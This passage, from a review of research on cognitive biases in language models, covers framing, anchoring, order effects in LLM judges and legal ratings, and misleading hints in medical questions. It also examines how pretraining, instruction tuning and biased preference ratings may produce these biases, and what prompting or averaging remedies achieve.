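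The smaller figures could be partly noise, because sensitivity counts every changed decision. If a model gave its less common answer in 5% of runs on each version of a dilemma, its decisions would differ by chance in 9.5% of pairs. The results also depend on who wrote the dilemmas. Every model had an anchoring sensitivity above 11% on those written by the DeepSeek model, but close to zero on the rest.

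Sensitivity to five of the biases was higher in dilemmas whose Prolog program needed more steps. Between the simplest dilemmas (up to 4 steps) and the most complex (more than 11), it rose by 34 percentage points for confirmation bias, 23 for framing, 10 for availability, 9 for the bandwagon effect and 4 for anchoring. It did not change significantly for overconfidence. It fell by 17 points for hindsight bias and 18 for hyperbolic discounting, the two biases with the highest sensitivity overall.

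### Stating the principles first

*Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli, 2026) tests whether adding instructions to the prompt reduces sensitivity in the same six models. The table gives sensitivity across all eight biases.

| Added instruction | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| Reason step by step | 16.1% |
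| Explain why the decision might be biased | 13.3% |
| Avoid the influence of any cognitive bias | 10.3% |
| Act as an unbiased software engineer | 10.2% |
| Both of the previous two | 8.3% |
| State the relevant best practices, then use them to decide | 7.2% |
| The same, with the warning to avoid bias | 6.3% |

None of the first five instructions or combinations significantly reduced any single bias. The warning and the role together had a significant effect only when the researchers pooled results across all biases and models. The role alone had little effect, much like the rational-investor prompt that Bini and colleagues tried.

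Stating best practices first, along with the warning, cut sensitivity by about half. The reduction was significant for six of the eight biases. Anchoring fell, but not significantly, and hindsight bias did not improve. On the most complex dilemmas, sensitivity fell from 17.0% to 12.2%, which was also not significant.

Sovrano and colleagues note that a dilemma rarely states the principles needed to solve it. For example, an engineer who asks whether to copy or reuse some code doesn't usually mention that duplication makes code harder to maintain. The model has to supply that principle, and they suggest that a cue in the prompt gives it an easier way to reach an answer. Writing the principle down first makes it easier to check the options against it.

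The results for hindsight bias fit this account. Sensitivity was lowest when the researchers supplied principles taken from the Prolog programs, but asking the model to write its own principles did not reduce sensitivity and could increase it. If the prompt already describes a major outage, the model may write principles that count against the decision that preceded the outage.

But the experiment did not test the explanation directly. In the benchmark, the right answer is the one that follows good engineering practice, so prompting the model for best practices also reveals which standard to apply. Prompting it for equally long but irrelevant principles, as a control, would help separate these effects. The method may also work less well where experts disagree about the principles.

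It is also unclear how much the remedy would help in ordinary use. Sovrano and colleagues took 40 dilemmas in which the remedy had originally prevented a changed decision and replaced the choice between A and B with "What do you suggest?" Without the remedy, sensitivity was 40% for both GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. With it, sensitivity was 27.5% for GPT-4o mini and 30% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither difference was statistically clear, even though the selection of dilemmas favoured the remedy.

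Explicit cues may also be rare. In a collection of developers' conversations with ChatGPT, the researchers confirmed such cues in 97 of 5,269 coding prompts, or 1.8%. This is a minimum, because they did not check the prompts their software had filtered out.

Step-by-step reasoning worked poorly here, although it nearly removed belief bias in one model. The premises of a logic problem contain everything needed for the answer, whereas a model facing a software dilemma must decide what matters. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) also found no general benefit from reasoning. It tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, allowing the reasoning models up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. None became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer, and no family's reasoning model was less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart.

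### Biased remarks earlier in a conversation

Most tests put the whole problem in one prompt, but users often make several remarks before they ask for a decision. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested for nine biases from Malberg and colleagues' collection after a neutral remark from the user, after a remark that was an example of biased thinking, and with no earlier remark. The difference in results between the biased and neutral remarks measures the effect of the biased content, and the difference between a neutral remark and none measures the effect of having any earlier remark.

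The table gives average bias scores without their plus or minus signs for four of the eight models.

| Model | No remark | Neutral remark | Biased remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

Scores were higher with a biased remark than with no remark in six of the eight models. But a neutral remark also raised scores in seven, and in five of these the biased remark raised them significantly less than the neutral one. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an openly biased statement makes the model respond more cautiously. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku had significantly higher scores after a biased remark than after a neutral one.

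The models did not pick up the specific bias in a user's remark. A remark that showed anchoring, for example, affected a model's own anchoring no more than remarks that showed other biases did. Only the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, rose consistently in all eight models, and it rose whichever bias the remark showed.

Unsigned scores rise with noise as well as bias, so an earlier remark may raise the score by making answers more erratic without making them more biased. The paper describes two ways of calculating the score, one from the model's numerical answers and one from an answer key.

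### Misleading hints and real evidence

BiasMedQA, an early medical test set, measures how far a single sentence can lower a model's accuracy. In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) took 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and added a sentence that favoured a wrong answer. There were seven such sentences, including one saying that most of the model's colleagues thought the wrong answer was correct and another saying that doctors most often made that diagnosis in such cases.

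GPT-4 answered 72.7% of the original questions correctly, and its accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on average when a hint was present. Accuracy fell by 18 points for GPT-3.5 and 20 for Llama 2 70B. The sentence about colleagues lowered accuracy the most, by 25 points on average across the six models.

Schmidgall and colleagues tried to reduce the bias with a short warning about it, an example of a biased answer, or a pair of examples with one biased and one correct answer. The warning raised accuracy on the biased questions by 3.5 to 6.5 points in every model but one. With the pair of examples, GPT-4 reached 75.2%, better than its score on the original questions, though examples might have improved that score too. The pair of examples made Llama 2 70B less accurate.

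All these models are now old. Yun and colleagues found a small wording effect in newer models, but their prompts supplied the relevant trial evidence, so the result doesn't show how those models would respond to the hints in BiasMedQA.

Some of the hints would be real evidence in a hospital. How often doctors make a diagnosis in similar cases indicates something about its base rate, and colleagues may know something the model doesn't. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and a particular wrong answer 25%, so the odds are 2:1. Suppose also that colleagues are four times as likely to favour the second answer if it is correct as if the first is. If the model learns that they favour the second answer, it should change the odds to 2:4 and switch. A model that started with 90% and 5% should not switch, because its odds would only fall from 18:1 to 18:4.

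Weaker models may have lost more accuracy partly because they know less and so have more reason to defer to colleagues. In this test, deferring always leads to a wrong answer because the hint is always wrong. Other hints carry almost no information about the diagnosis. One is only a statement that people from the patient's cultural background often use herbal remedies for a certain condition.

A researcher could separate the two cases by varying the source's reliability, as Jhang did with anchors. One prompt might say that the colleagues had been right in 90% of similar cases, and another that a computer had picked their answer at random. If the model's answer shifts equally with both prompts, the phrase itself is probably triggering a learned tendency to agree. The same test would work for the example of the developer who has always had good results with shallow testing.

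### The order of evidence

Changing the order of evidence leaves its content the same. In Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds of guilt first by the strength of the prosecution's evidence and then by that of the defence gives the same result as multiplying in the opposite order. (If the two pieces of evidence are related, the second factor must take account of the first, but the final odds are still the same.)

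In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10, and half the time they also gave a rating after the first part of the evidence. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with lawyers, judges and members of the public.

| | Final rating, guilt evidence first | Final rating, guilt evidence last | Difference |
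|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave more weight to the evidence that came last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o, and asking for an earlier rating made it larger in all three. Unlike people, GPT-4o also gave higher final ratings of guilt whenever it had rated the case before, even if the evidence of innocence came last.

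Changing the instructions did not reliably reduce the order effect. Telling GPT-4o to think carefully reduced it by an average of 0.32 points, but the same instruction did not clearly change it in GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased it by an average of 0.39 points. These averages come from only six cases.

### The order and labels of options

Developers often ask a language model to judge which of two answers is better. If the model picks answer X when X comes first but Y when Y comes first, it has chosen the first position both times, and researchers call this a flip.

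In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models judge pairs of news article summaries. All the summaries of an article were about the same length, because judges tend to prefer longer ones. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. The share of pairs for which the judge's pick changed with the order ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

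The direction of the flips shows a bias. A high flip rate alone does not, because a judge that tossed a coin would flip on half the pairs. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first-placed summary in both orders 52 times as often as the second-placed one. When the article came after the summaries, the model favoured the second position. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the favoured position was the one next to the article.

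A judge model's preference for the first or second answer can change with the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that, on pairs where order affected its verdict, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever answer came second in 794 cases and whichever came first in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second, by 273 to 27. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), however, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one task and use the same correction on another.

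A judge can pick the same winner in both orders of the options and still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with a set of reference answers. When a judge's verdict stayed the same in both orders, it agreed with the reference 60% to 69% of the time, so discarding the verdicts that flipped would still leave many errors. When the verdict flipped, the judge's first verdict agreed with the reference 47% to 51% of the time. A rate near half is unsurprising, because a judge that names a different winner in each order must be right exactly once.

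Option order matters less when the answer is clear. In *Maya a1* (2026), Gemma 4 31B classified short texts with at least 96.6% accuracy, and rotating the list of categories changed at most 2.4% of its answers.

Option labels can have a separate effect. Oh and Demberg asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. The original prompt called the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2". The table shows how often a model's choice of outcome changed under three alterations to the prompt.

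| Model | Labels become (A) and (B) | Labels swapped, outcomes stay in place | Outcomes swapped, labels stay in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 65% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 10% | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 39% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 37% | 19% |

Mistral seems to have preferred a position in the list, although Oh and Demberg conclude that it preferred a particular label. A model that always chose "Case 1" would have changed its choice of outcome whenever the labels were swapped, but Mistral rarely did. Llama 3.1 70B was more sensitive to the swapped labels than to the swapped outcomes.

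These preferences can look like moral values if the order of the options is not balanced. In the earlier study that Oh and Demberg re-examined, the software that generated the cases put some kinds of outcome first about three times as often as second. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to prefer saving pets to saving people in about 75% of the relevant cases.

### Attention that looks only backwards

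Part of the order effect comes from causal masking, which means that a language model computes its internal representation of each token only from that token and the ones before it. When a model compares two summaries, it processes the first without any information from the second, but it can use the first while processing the second. Swapping the summaries therefore changes the computation, even though the prompt contains the same material.

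*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that causal masking favours earlier tokens, and that this advantage grows over successive layers. Early tokens can influence all the later ones, which then pass that influence on. Many models also encode the distance between tokens in a way that favours nearby text, which counteracts this advantage. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combines these effects and finds that influence is often U-shaped, highest at the beginning and end of a prompt.

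*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that models were much less accurate when the question and answer options came before the passage than when the passage came first. With the options first, the model has to process them before it has seen the passage. In nine pairs of models, the drop was nearly the same before and after instruction tuning, so it is unlikely that this training caused the drop by leaving models unfamiliar with the format. Five worked examples in the unusual format raised accuracy by only 3.1%. The models could still recall the options, which rules out forgetting as the main explanation.

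Causal masking explains why order can matter, but not which position a model will prefer. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer in one test, and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its preference when the article moved. Training and the rest of the prompt must also affect the preference. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists architecture, training text and human ratings as the three main causes of cognitive bias.

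### Averaging over orders

The simplest remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and count a flip as a tie, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. If the model's probabilities are available, averaging them can recover more information. Suppose that a judge's log odds for preferring X to Y are

*q* + *b* when X comes first, and *q* − *b* when Y comes first,

where *q* is its view of the answers' quality and *b* is the advantage of coming first. If *q* is 0.4 and *b* is 1, the log odds are 1.4 and −0.6, so the judge flips. The average is 0.4, which correctly favours X and no longer depends on *b*.

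With more options, a developer can rotate the list so that each option appears once in every position. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) describes a method that does this and corrects for preferred labels. On two tasks with 20 options, it reduced the flip rate from 33% to 14% and 18%, but the model had to process 20 versions of each prompt. Averaging removes the position effect completely only if *b* is the same for every option. Rotation also leaves most options next to the same neighbours, so any effect of those neighbours remains.

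Another approach is to let the judge declare a tie. When Zarei and colleagues combined this option with an instruction to assess the summaries on separate criteria first, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations of judge and layout. Asking for reasoning is less dependable on its own. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), it increased the estimated position bias in three small models and reversed its direction in a fourth.

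Scoring each answer separately avoids the effect of answer order, but the order of the possible grades can still matter. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the grades changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Randomly shuffling the grades helped.

A remedy for order effects can lower accuracy. Hanna (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested a method in which the model answers a multiple-choice question without being given the options, and software then picks the option closest in meaning. Option order therefore can't affect the result, but accuracy fell significantly. Using a language model to match the answer to an option reduced the loss.

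## How training puts a bias in: pretraining, instruction tuning and human ratings

A cue in a prompt can bias a model only if training has made the model respond to it. Training could do this in three ways. Pretraining text contains people's biased judgments, along with discussions of them. People who wrote the example answers for instruction tuning may have made the same errors, and the raters in preference training can be biased too.

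### Before and after tuning

If tuning creates biases, models should show more bias after it than before. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison in three model families.

One of their tests measures the certainty effect, which is the tendency to overvalue an outcome because it is certain. The model chooses between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. In the control version, it chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, so both chances are a quarter of what they were. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the $4,000 gamble is better in the first version when

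0.8 × *u*(4,000) > *u*(3,000)

and better in the control version when 0.2 × *u*(4,000) > 0.25 × *u*(3,000), which is the same condition. Expected utility theory therefore requires the same choice both times. People tend to take the $3,000 when it is certain and the gamble on $4,000 otherwise. The bias score is the share of answers choosing the $3,000 when it is certain minus the share choosing it in the control version.

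Two more scores measure belief bias, one for valid arguments and one for invalid ones. Each shows how much more accurate the model is when a conclusion's believability points to the right answer than when the argument uses made-up words.

| Model | Training | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid | Belief bias, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Pretraining only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002 | Instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
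| text-davinci-003 | Instruction and preference training | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | Pretraining only | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | Pretraining only | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every tuned model scored higher than its pretrained counterpart on all three measures, although a few of the differences were not significant. Results for another bias, the effect of adding a decoy option, were mixed. The increase from 0.24 to 0.67 suggests that preference training strengthens the certainty effect, but the exact differences between the GPT-3 versions are not public.

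The pretrained models may have scored low on bias partly because they could not do the tasks. In the decoy test, GPT-3 almost always chose the last option, whatever it was. On the logic problems, accuracy and bias rose together across the three GPT-3 versions.

Itzhak and colleagues also gave the pretrained models a few examples of the question format, using unrelated choices such as a white shirt or a black one. Mistral's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as in the tuned version, so the tendency was apparently there before tuning. But the other pretrained models' scores stayed low, so this doesn't explain the whole difference between pretrained and tuned models.

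### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning using a method they call cross-tuning. They took two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and two instruction sets, Tulu 2 and Flan. Tulu 2 contains conversations between a user and an assistant, while Flan contains more than 1,000 language tasks written as single questions and answers. They tuned each model on each set three times, producing 12 tuned models. The three runs differed only in the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples.

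They chose OLMo and T5 because the original tuned versions of these models leaned in opposite directions on two biases. On belief bias for valid arguments, for example, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. If the instruction data caused such differences, models tuned on the same set should have similar biases. If pretraining caused them, models with the same base should have similar biases, whichever set they were tuned on.

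To compare the models, the researchers gave each one a bias vector, a list of its scores on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' tests. They then grouped the vectors by base model or by instruction set and calculated how well each grouping fitted, using the silhouette score. For a single model, this is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is its average distance from the other models in its own group and *b* is its average distance from those in the other group. A score of 1 means tight, widely separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. The score for a grouping is the average over all the models.

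| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 bias scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction set | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By an algorithm that looks for similar models | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The last column uses a longer vector with a separate score for each scenario. Grouping the models by base model fitted significantly better than chance with both vectors, but grouping them by instruction set did so only with the longer one. With the longer vectors, the algorithm sorted all but two of the models by base model, though it had no information about their origins.

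In Itzhak and colleagues' experiments, pretraining affected a model's pattern of biases more than the choice of instruction set did, but most of the distance between any two models' patterns had other sources. Two models with different pretrained bases were on average 12% further apart than two with the same base (1.327 against 1.183). Two models tuned on different instruction sets were 4% further apart than two tuned on the same set. On the project's web page, Itzhak and colleagues make a stronger claim than these distances support, writing that pretraining "overwhelmingly determines" the pattern.

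Some of the variation in bias scores came from the random seed. Three versions of OLMo tuned on Tulu 2, differing only in their seeds, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias. For each bias, Itzhak and colleagues also compared the average score over three seeds with the original tuned model's score. The correlation was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so the original scores account for only about a quarter to a third of the variance in the averages. Part of the mismatch may come from the use of a tuning method that needs less compute because it trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

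The average scores for individual biases don't all follow the same pattern:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu 2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect depends on the base model, since all six versions of OLMo scored higher than all six versions of T5. Loss aversion depends on the instruction set, since all six models tuned on Tulu 2 scored higher than all six tuned on Flan. Of the 32 biases in the published scores, only framing and belief bias separate the base models this completely, and only loss aversion separates the instruction sets. This is a strict test for such noisy scores, but it shows that the overall result doesn't describe every bias.

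"Pretraining" here also covers everything else that differs between the base models. T5 has more parameters than OLMo, and its architecture processes the whole prompt in both directions, while OLMo's processes it from left to right. Architecture can itself produce order effects, so the experiment doesn't show that the difference comes from the models' pretraining text, let alone from a particular kind of text.

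A replication used Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, whose architectures are more alike. It covered six versions that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tulu data or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction set. However, one group of developers made all three Mistral versions and none of the Llama versions, so grouping by base model also separated that group's tuning methods from everyone else's. All four base models are small and old, and neither experiment varied preference training.

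### Changing the pretraining data

A more direct test would keep the architecture fixed and change only the pretraining text, but Itzhak and colleagues ruled this out as too expensive. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 25 models that other researchers had already trained, each with about a billion parameters and differing only in pretraining data. However, it measured social stereotypes, not cognitive biases. Its bias score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model prefers the stereotyped version, so 50% means no overall preference.

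Changing the data had mixed effects. Removing text from Reddit brought the gender score closer to 50% on both tests, but raised the race score on one and lowered it on the other. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter rated highest raised the score by 3.7 points with one collection of text and lowered it by 1.9 points with another.

Yahia and colleagues also followed several models through training. In OLMo 2 1B, the stereotype score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little overall during later training. The model's preference for a stereotype tended to be stronger when the stereotype's words appeared together more often in the pretraining text. This is only a correlation, but it connects a bias to measurable features of the text, which the cross-tuning experiment does not.

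Cognitive biases may develop differently from social biases. A model can learn a stereotype early in training, since a stereotype can consist of an association between two words, but a framing effect appears only once the model can interpret a choice well enough to answer it. Biases about groups also seem to vary in origin. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports that models' answers begin to favor one side in geopolitical disputes during the training that follows pretraining.

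In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) controlled all the training data by building a tiny model from scratch. It had about 10 million parameters and learned only from a million equations like 0.5 × 100 = 50, the kind of calculation needed to find the average payoff of a gamble. They made four versions of the data, in which the probabilities and amounts were either spread evenly or distributed as they are in real life, and the answers were either all correct or had a 50% chance of having the wrong sign.

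The researchers then measured how much of the variance in people's choices between gambles the model's internal activations could explain. On a set of about 13,000 problems, the results were:

| Training data | Variance in people's choices explained |
|---|---|
| Realistic frequencies, correct answers | 70.8% |
| Even frequencies, correct answers | 69.3% |
| Realistic frequencies, signs often wrong | 61.4% |
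| Even frequencies, signs often wrong | 57.5% |
| No training | 21.0% |

The model's activations predicted human choices even though its training data contained no human judgments or ordinary language, so a network doesn't need biased human text to develop such activations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some biases, in people as well as models, may come from errors in calculating averages. But their measure shows how well the activations predict people's choices, not what the model would choose, so it can't establish that the model had a bias. Realistic frequencies in the training data also improved the predictions less than correct answers did.

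Pretraining text contains both biased judgments and psychology papers that describe them. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026) argues that such papers could become self-fulfilling prophecies. In four studies of economic biases, GPT-4o and Qwen tended to follow reports of what people had done, even when the reports made clear that the behaviour did not reflect those people's preferences. These reports were in the prompt, so the studies didn't test whether a model picks up a bias by training on papers about it.

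### Biased raters

In preference training, developers usually train a reward model on raters' comparisons of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters' random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but the reward model learns errors that are consistently in one direction.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists biases documented by psychologists that could affect human raters, including risk aversion, acquiescence (a tendency to agree) and giving extra weight to whatever comes first or last. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer influences its rating too much. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that working conditions could also distort ratings.

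There is some direct evidence that raters' errors don't cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of ratings and found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in a particular direction. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. But the raters were judging harm, not probability or logic. The inconsistent raters may also have held different views from the rest, in which case leaving them out removed opinions as well as errors.

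A preference for familiar text is easier to connect to cognitive bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, studied why chatbots give such similar answers to open requests, such as one for a joke about coffee. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to give a higher score for overall helpfulness to the answer that a pretrained model found more probable. (Familiar wording may also be clearer, which would be a good reason to call it more helpful, so not all of this preference is necessarily an error.)

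*Verbalized Sampling* models a rating as the answer's true quality plus *α* times the logarithm of its probability under the pretrained model. Preference training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If *β* is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + *α*/*β*) × *e*^(quality/*β*)

When two answers are equally good, the last factor cancels, and the exponent makes the answer that the pretrained model gave more often more common still. Suppose, with invented figures, that *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.1, so the exponent is 6. If the pretrained model gave one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, the trained model will give the first 92% of the time, because the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁶, or about 11.4.

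The same process could strengthen a cognitive bias. Suppose a pretrained model takes the certain $3,000 in 60% of cases and chooses evenly between the two options in the control version, which gives it a certainty effect of 0.10. If raters consider all the choices equally good but like familiar text, preference training raises the 60% to 92% and leaves the 50% unchanged. The certainty effect then rises to 0.42, even if no rater prefers certainty. Nobody has yet shown that this process explains an actual cognitive bias.

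Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested what happens when raters favour biased answers. They turned Malberg and colleagues' tests, except those on stereotyping, into pairs of one biased and one unbiased answer. They labelled the biased answer as better in a fixed share of cases and trained Mistral 7B on these labels. Before this training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time.

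| Biased labels for each sound one | Unbiased answers, ordinary training | Unbiased answers, suspect labels given less weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When raters chose the biased answer 75% of the time, the trained model gave it about 98% of the time. This increase occurs because the standard reward model converts 3-to-1 odds into a reward that is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1, for the biased answer. Always giving the biased answer therefore gets a higher average reward than giving it 75% of the time, so training pushes the rate past 75%. When the labels were evenly split, the two answers had equal rewards, and the model's rate of biased answers stayed close to its starting value.

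The last column comes from a remedy in which a second language model estimates how likely each label is to reflect a bias, and training gives the suspect labels less weight. The remedy depends on the second model recognising the bias. For the 21 types of bias that it judged with more than 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For four types that it judged little better than chance, the gain was at most 1 percentage point. The method also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the second model where it consistently chose the wrong answer.

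The raters in this experiment were simulated, and all the training questions were designed to reveal a bias. Ordinary preference data contains few such questions, and real raters may favour the biased answer less often. The experiment shows that biased ratings can create a strong bias, but not how often they do.

### Which stage is responsible

According to the cross-tuning study, tuning brings out biases that pretraining already put in place. Other evidence suggests that tuning creates or enlarges them. *Instructed to Bias* found higher scores after tuning in all three model families, and Cheung and colleagues found omission and yes–no biases in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in its pretrained version. Bini and colleagues conjecture that preference training makes models' choices more human-like. Huang and colleagues use a classification that attributes a whole group of biases to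 such training, but this is a premise of their benchmark, not a result.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they compare different things. Cross-tuning can detect only differences between instruction sets. If Tulu 2 and Flan both strengthened a bias by the same amount, every tuned model would show the increase, and the grouping would not show that instruction tuning caused it. Belief bias on invalid arguments may be such a case. In the original tuned models, it rose from 0.00 to 0.53 in OLMo and from 0.03 to 0.39 in T5, although their base models and instruction data were different. Pretraining can therefore account for much of the difference between two tuned models, even if tuning greatly increases the bias in both.

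Comparisons before and after tuning are weaker when the pretrained model can't do the task. They also usually involve only one tuned version of each model. Changing only the seed moved one OLMo score from −0.53 to 0.27, so a difference in one bias between one base model and one chatbot could be partly luck. A rise that recurs across several model families, as belief bias did, is more convincing.

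Instruction tuning may also cause some of the effects attributed to preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through the same sequence of training stages. One lost most of its output variety during instruction tuning and the other during preference training. If losing variety strengthens a model's most common tendency, either stage could increase a bias, depending on how developers train the model.

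Later training may even have reversed some biases in newer models. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* also recorded the direction of six biases in its seven models, all from 2025 or later. Only anchoring went in the same direction as in people, with an average score of 0.16. The framing effect was reversed, at −0.34, and three other biases went in the opposite direction in all seven models, though not significantly. The paper suggests that preference training may have overcorrected. The largest reversal was for loss aversion, but we would also expect this from a model that simply maximises the average payoff, which need not be an error.

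This evidence comes from only five test items per bias. It also conflicts with Chandramouli and Gernand's results, in which all six models showed the human framing effect, so the reversal may come more from the items than from training. The paper tested only finished models, so we can't tell from it what preference training changed. Outsiders can't compare closed models before and after that training. In 2023, Itzhak and colleagues could use GPT-4 only as a reference point because OpenAI had not released its pretrained version.

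## What the cases share, and when a departure is an error

The table compares the biases from the earlier sections. The sources it lists are best guesses, and several are based on experiments with small or old models.

| Bias | Standard | Feature that should not matter | Do people show it? | Likely source | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | Invariance | Positive or negative wording | Yes | The pretrained model, in one study | Still large in several 2025 models |
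| Anchoring | Invariance, if the number is random | A number mentioned beforehand | Yes | Unclear; strongest when the model is unsure | Weaker for random numbers, mixed for scoring tasks |
| Base-rate neglect | Bayes' theorem | None (the model ignores a relevant figure) | Yes | Trouble finding and combining figures in prose | Almost none when a table gives the figures |
| Conjunction fallacy | Probability axioms | How well an added detail fits a description | Yes | Unclear | None on average in the leading models tested |
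| Belief bias | Logical validity | Whether the conclusion is believable | Yes | Possibly pretraining text, then instruction tuning | Almost none in the best reasoning models |
| Omission bias | Consistent choice between outcomes | Which outcome follows from doing nothing | Yes, less strongly | Chatbot training | Weaker in larger models |
| Yes–no bias | Invariance | Whether "yes" or "no" stands for an option | Not in the main comparison | Chatbot training | No steady change |
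| Order effects | Invariance | Order of options or evidence | Yes, for evidence | Left-to-right processing, and training | Weaker for evidence, still strong in some judges |
| Response to biasing cues | Invariance | A remark that favours one option | Yes | Unclear | Little evidence on the newest models |

In every row except base-rate neglect, the answer changes with a feature that should make no difference. In base-rate neglect, the error is to ignore something relevant. Most of the features that should make no difference carry information in ordinary life. A doctor's choice of which rate to quote can be informative, an asking price is evidence of what a seller will accept, and valid arguments from true premises have true conclusions. A model that has learned to respond to such features may keep doing so in an experiment where they are irrelevant. Researchers can therefore agree on what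 a model did but disagree about whether it made a mistake.

### Three broad test sets

Malberg and colleagues wrote a template for each of the 30 biases, had GPT-4o fill in the details to make the 30,000 tests, and gave the tests to 20 models from eight developers. The models could reason freely before choosing an option. A manual check of 300 tests found three with serious flaws.

Malberg and colleagues found every bias they tested in at least some of the models. Information bias, the tendency to seek information that cannot affect the decision, had the highest average score, 0.54. The framing effect averaged 0.41. They found no clear link between how biased a model was and its size or general capability.

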